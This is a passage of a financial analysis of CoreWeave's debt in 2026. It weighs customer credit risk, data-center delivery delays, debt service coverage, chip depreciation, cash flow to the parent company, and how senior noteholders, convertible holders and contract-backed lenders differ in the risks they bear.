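Large AI orders sometimes fall through. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had committed to buying more than 13 gigawatts of power equipment, then canceled turbine orders and took write-downs of roughly $3.7 billion. Rachel Warren, a contributor to The Motley Fool, thought this was probably a one-off, but she also warned, the Foreign Policy Journal reported, that some AI infrastructure backlogs may be less firm than investors assume. CoreWeave's contracts are probably firmer than turbine orders. Its contract with Meta, at least, contains no right to cancel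 without cause.

If a laboratory ran out of money, CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else. That would have been easy in late 2026, when demand reportedly exceeded available capacity about tenfold. It would be much harder if investors stopped funding AI laboratories in general, because several would give up capacity at once.

The third-quarter increase in what customers owed for service already delivered deserves some caution. That amount rose by $1.74 billion, while quarterly revenue rose by only about $1.1 billion. Even if every customer paid three months after receiving the service, revenue growth would explain only about $1.1 billion of the increase. Some customers may have longer to pay, or CoreWeave may have sent large bills near the end of the quarter. Other customers were paying well in advance.

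The backlog understates the risk that a weak customer poses to noteholders. The parent fully guaranteed the May loan, which relies on two customers rated below investment grade. If one of them stopped paying, the parent would lose income at the same time as the May lenders looked to it to cover their shortfall.

Such guarantees now cover a large part of CoreWeave's debt. Global Data Center Hub reports that lenders on $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion have a claim on the company itself. Roughly half of the $41.6 billion is unsecured notes and convertibles that CoreWeave has sold since May 2025. The other half, about $20 billion, is owed mostly to lenders who have collateral and can also compete with noteholders for the parent's assets if the collateral falls short.

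### Whether CoreWeave will deliver on time

CoreWeave has had delays before. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company lowered its revenue forecast, blaming a developer's late data center, and cut its forecast of that year's capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. The spending cut was $8.5 billion at the midpoints. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, expected spending in 2026 to be well over twice the 2025 level.

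That delay did creditors little harm. The customer contracts kept their full value, according to CoreWeave, and the company spent less while it waited. A delay costs more if the chips have already arrived. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave brought deliveries forward, and capital spending reached $14.5 billion, above its forecast of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion. If it had borrowed the full $14.5 billion at its average rate of 7.9%, a three-month delay in using the equipment would cost about $286 million in interest, more than the quarter's operating income.

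Power is the most obvious place for a delay to start. By September, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts but only about 1.7 gigawatts in use. During the quarter, it contracted for more than 900 additional megawatts and brought about 200 megawatts into use, compared with nearly 500 the quarter before.

| Active power added each quarter | Time to bring the other 2.9 gigawatts into use |
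|---|---|
| 500 megawatts, as in the second quarter | about a year and a half |
| 200 megawatts, as in the third quarter | more than three and a half years |

CoreWeave doesn't need all of this power at once, and it may not have sold all of it yet. Its target of more than 1.85 gigawatts by the end of 2026 required only about 150 megawatts more. But it kept that target in November while raising its forecasts for revenue, profit and spending. Global Data Center Hub adds that more than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries such as India and Indonesia, where getting a grid connection on time can be harder than signing a power contract.

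The March loan limits how far CoreWeave can pass the cost of a delay on to its lenders. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), if a site has not met certain delivery requirements by a set date, the loan has a separate date for principal repayments on that site to begin. CoreWeave may therefore have to repay debt on a site that is not yet earning anything. The lenders would be repaid more or less on schedule, probably with money from the parent company.

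Noteholders have no similar protection. The parent owes them interest every April and October whether or not a building opens, but by then it might have used its spare cash to support the late project.

### Whether the income covers the debt

The answer for the third quarter of 2026 depends on which costs count.

| | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| EBITDA | $2.26 billion |
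| Operating income, after depreciation | $207 million |
| Interest expense | $846 million |
| Cash from operations | $1.98 billion |
| Cash spent on equipment and data centers | $9.44 billion |
| Capital spending as CoreWeave reports it | $14.5 billion |

CoreWeave's operating income was only a quarter of its interest, although EBITDA looked comfortable at 2.7 times interest. Most of the difference is about $1.9 billion of depreciation, which spreads the cost of chips and other equipment over their expected lives. CoreWeave doesn't pay depreciation in cash, but it must repay the loans it used to buy the equipment, so a lender can't ignore depreciation for long.

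Including principal gives a better test. At the end of March, CoreWeave had about $5.9 billion of principal to repay in cash during the rest of 2026, or nearly $2 billion a quarter. With third-quarter interest, that makes about $2.8 billion:

$2.26 billion ÷ $2.8 billion = about 0.8

This is a rough debt service coverage ratio for the whole company. CoreWeave's contract-backed loans require at least 1.15, and some require 1.35 or more. The true figure was probably a little lower than 0.8, because the March schedule leaves out later borrowing. On this measure, CoreWeave could not have met its debt payments from its earnings and needed prepayments, new borrowing or new shares.

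CoreWeave can fairly reply that much of its debt paid for capacity that had just opened or had not yet opened. Its individual loans also have a good record. In May 2024, a CoreWeave subsidiary agreed to borrow up to $7.5 billion. By March 2026 it owed $4.4 billion, after repaying $612 million in the first quarter. CoreWeave's debt was 5.2 times annualized EBITDA in the third quarter, down from 7.0 times at the end of 2025 but still well above the 3.3 times it projected for bond buyers in April.

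CoreWeave expects further growth to help. It aims to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion, according to EconoTimes. At the third-quarter margin, that would produce about $12.7 billion of EBITDA a year. But CoreWeave also expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, or about $4.4 billion a year. EBITDA would be 2.9 times interest, barely better than before. Growth has done little to raise this ratio because CoreWeave borrows to grow.

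CoreWeave's forecasts imply that its adjusted operating income will grow faster than its interest expense, rising from $379 million in the third quarter to between $747 million and $847 million in the fourth. Interest would still exceed that income by about $300 million, down from about $470 million. CoreWeave does not expect an adjusted profit until 2028, according to the Foreign Policy Journal.

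Lou Whiteman, another contributor to The Motley Fool, compares CoreWeave to a lemonade stand that sells lemonade for a dollar and spends a dollar on ingredients. He is therefore unimpressed by its revenue growth, and he argues that the case for investing depends on computing prices rising almost indefinitely.

The third-quarter figures partly support him. Revenue rose 42% from the second quarter, while average active power rose about 28%, assuming that CoreWeave added power evenly through each quarter. Revenue per megawatt therefore rose about 11%, probably because of higher prices. That increase brought in roughly $360 million, without which CoreWeave would have had an operating loss of about $150 million. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that most of CoreWeave's growth came from new capacity, and that it would not have made an operating profit without higher prices.

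Whiteman's argument is weaker as a warning about the debt. CoreWeave has already agreed the prices in its long-term contracts, so falling market prices would not reduce what those customers owe. The March loan also requires its borrower to hedge some power costs and at least 95% of its expected floating-rate debt. If a contract's payments cover its loan at the start, they should therefore keep covering it as long as the equipment works. Lower prices would hurt the parent first, through its short-term business, and then every creditor when contracts came up for renewal.

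CoreWeave's reported interest expense also understates the cost of its debt. Companies can add interest on unfinished projects to the cost of the asset instead of counting it as an expense. CoreWeave did this with $97 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost a fifth of the interest and related costs on its debt. This treatment doesn't save any cash, and the $97 million will appear in later accounts as depreciation.

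### Whether the chips will earn for long enough

CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, about a year longer than its average contract. If the servers were useful for only four years, depreciation would be 50% higher. Applying that increase to all third-quarter depreciation would add about $950 million in expenses and turn the operating income of $207 million into a loss of more than $740 million.

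A different estimate would not change how much cash CoreWeave has. Lenders care more about whether the chips can still earn money when the debt is due, and the evidence from 2026 is encouraging. In August, chief executive Michael Intrator said that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier (Fortune, 2026). In November, management said that prices for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, introduced in 2020 and 2022, were 30% to 50% higher than in the second quarter.

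This is good evidence that old chips can still be useful, but weaker evidence of what they will earn in 2031. The figures come from management's comments to analysts, not from a published price index. Global Data Center Hub calls part of the quarter's improvement "scarcity pricing" and expects it to end when supply catches up. CoreWeave and its competitors are spending heavily to increase that supply. Customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones, but they may not want the old ones once new chips are plentiful, because new chips do more work for the same electricity.

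Most of CoreWeave's contract-backed lenders don't depend much on old chips, because they get their money back while the first contracts are still running. The August loan is the exception, since it outlasts the average contract backing it by about two years.

Suppose a subsidiary borrows $1 billion at 10% and repays it in five equal annual payments. Each payment is about $264 million. After three years, it still owes:

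$264 million ÷ 1.10 + $264 million ÷ 1.10² = about $458 million

If the contract ends then, repaying nearly half the loan depends on finding another customer. Suppose the first contract brought in $506 million a year, and power, rent and other running costs were $150 million. The remaining $356 million is 1.35 times the annual loan payment. Running costs would not fall with the rental price, so a new contract at a price 18% lower would leave only enough to pay the lenders, with nothing for the parent. A 30% drop would leave the subsidiary about $60 million short each year. At late-2026 prices, the subsidiary would have money left over after paying the lenders.

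The senior notes sold in April are due in October 2031 and the convertibles a year later. Chips that CoreWeave bought in 2026 will be five or six years old by then, at or near the end of the useful life it assigns them in its accounts. Repayment therefore depends on CoreWeave saving some of the income from these chips or, more realistically, having newer chips and new contracts that allow it to refinance the notes.

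### Whether enough cash reaches the parent

CoreWeave pays roughly $1 billion a year in interest (about $850 million plus €170 million) on the notes and convertibles it sold between May 2025 and June 2026, not counting the September convertibles. The subsidiaries that hold customer contracts can send money to the parent only after paying their own lenders and filling their reserves. For the March loan, the reserve covers about three months of debt payments and operating costs.

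A subsidiary at the minimum coverage ratio of 1.35 has about 26% of its income left after paying its lenders, or 13% at a ratio of 1.15. If every subsidiary were at its minimum, together they would need about $4 billion a year of income after running costs to pay the noteholders' interest at the higher ratio, or about $8 billion at the lower one. CoreWeave's third-quarter EBITDA was equivalent to about $9 billion a year. The interest looks affordable while subsidiaries are doing well, but it may leave little for the parent's other needs, such as its share of the cost of new equipment.

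The due dates are more favorable to noteholders. This table combines CoreWeave's repayment schedule at the end of March with the notes it sold in April and June.

| Principal due | Debts at 31 March 2026 | Notes sold in April and June |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | $6.1 billion | None |
| 2027 | $5.7 billion | None |
| 2028 | $3.8 billion | None |
| 2029 | $2.9 billion | None |
| 2030 | $2.3 billion | None |
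| 2031 and later | $4.4 billion | $8.0 billion and €2 billion |

CoreWeave doesn't have to repay any of its senior notes until June 2030. Almost all of the $4.4 billion in the last row is also notes and convertibles, so the secured loans it had drawn by March 2026 should be almost fully repaid by the end of 2030. The chips and any remaining contract income would then be available to repay the parent's creditors. That would help noteholders, though CoreWeave could undo the benefit by pledging the same assets again. It has also drawn more secured loans since March.

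The payments due before 2030 are a more immediate problem. They include much of the $5 billion that CoreWeave owed to equipment makers and a software supplier, at an effective interest rate of about 10%. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $2.2 billion of unrestricted cash and $1.1 billion of restricted cash. Over the next two quarters, it spent $13.2 billion more on its business and equipment than its operations brought in. At that rate, the unrestricted cash would have lasted about a month. CoreWeave's ability to pay therefore depends far more on receiving new funding on time than on the cash it holds.

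Much of that funding came from unsecured lenders. CoreWeave's total debt rose by about $22 billion between March and September, and roughly two-thirds of the increase came from notes and convertibles. In November, Agrawal ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent through 2027 "at current yields". He also expected the parent to take on less than $5 billion of new debt of any kind in that period, Dina reported. If the parent secures that debt on its own assets, existing noteholders will rank behind another lender.

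CoreWeave relies on its customers' money instead. It expected $9 billion in prepayments and deposits by early 2027, including more than $3 billion for equipment already in use. That portion is especially helpful because CoreWeave can spend it without first building what the customer paid for. The full $9 billion would cover about two years of interest at the level forecast for the fourth quarter, but CoreWeave will probably need most of it for construction.

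The Foreign Policy Journal puts CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2027 at $48 billion. Its $36 billion figure for 2026 is slightly below CoreWeave's forecast of $37 billion to $39 billion, so the 2027 figure may be imprecise too. If loans secured on contracts funded 75% to 90% of the $48 billion, CoreWeave would have to find between $4.8 billion and $12 billion elsewhere. The $9 billion of prepayments and up to $5 billion of parent debt could cover that. CoreWeave would still need at least $36 billion of secured loans in one year, about twice the combined size of the four large loans it arranged in March, May, August and December 2026.

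Intrator plans to get most of the money for 2027 from customers and hardware partners, with only a "limited amount" of outside funding, Wheatley reported. If CoreWeave spends $48 billion, "most" means more than $24 billion, but the expected prepayments total only $9 billion. Hardware partners would have to supply much of the rest. If they let CoreWeave pay later, that is also debt, and in March it cost more than the average loan. CoreWeave could instead spend less. It had spent $30.65 billion by September, so its 2026 forecast implied that spending would fall sharply in the fourth quarter, to between $6.4 billion and $8.4 billion.

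CoreWeave's ability to slow its growth counts in its favor. If it stopped buying chips, it would no longer need to finance new ones, and the contracts it is already serving would keep bringing in money. But it couldn't stop at once without failing customers who are waiting for capacity, and those customers could then withhold payment or end their contracts. Noteholders would be safest if CoreWeave delivered the capacity it had already sold and then grew more slowly. Shareholders, who elect the board, may prefer that it keep growing.

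### What each creditor depends on

The same weakness can be harmless to one creditor and serious for another.

| | Lenders with a claim on Meta's contract | Senior noteholders | Convertible holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | Only Meta matters | All large customers matter | All large customers matter |
| CoreWeave delivers on time | They can refuse to fund a site that isn't ready | The parent pays for the delay | Delay also hurts the shares |
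| Income covers debt | The contract has to cover its own loan | The whole company has to cover its debts | The whole company has to cover its debts |
| Chips stay useful | Mainly if Meta stops paying | Until October 2031 | Until October 2032 |
| Cash reaches the parent | Little effect unless the parent fails | Essential | Essential |
| CoreWeave can refinance | Little effect, because they are repaid gradually | Essential in 2030 to 2032 | Essential unless the shares recover |

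Rating agencies have made a similar distinction since April. They rated the Meta-backed loan of December investment grade, but rated the May and August loans and CoreWeave itself junk. The agencies evidently regard Meta's contract as strong protection for lenders with a claim on it, but don't think CoreWeave's contracts as a whole make the company a safe borrower.

The ratings can't show how likely several problems are to happen together. If investors stopped funding AI laboratories, some customers would struggle to pay, rental prices would fall as those customers gave up capacity, and lenders would be least willing to refinance CoreWeave's debt when it needed them to. Someone lending against Meta's contract would still have a customer that could pay, but senior noteholders would face all of these problems at once.

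Convertible holders rank equally with senior noteholders but would be worse off if CoreWeave ran into trouble late. Over the first five years, a senior noteholder collects $487.50 of interest on each $1,000 note, while a convertible holder collects only $87.50 and so has less to offset a later loss. In exchange, convertible holders have an option that pays only if the shares rise above $119.60, which requires CoreWeave to do considerably better than repay its debts.
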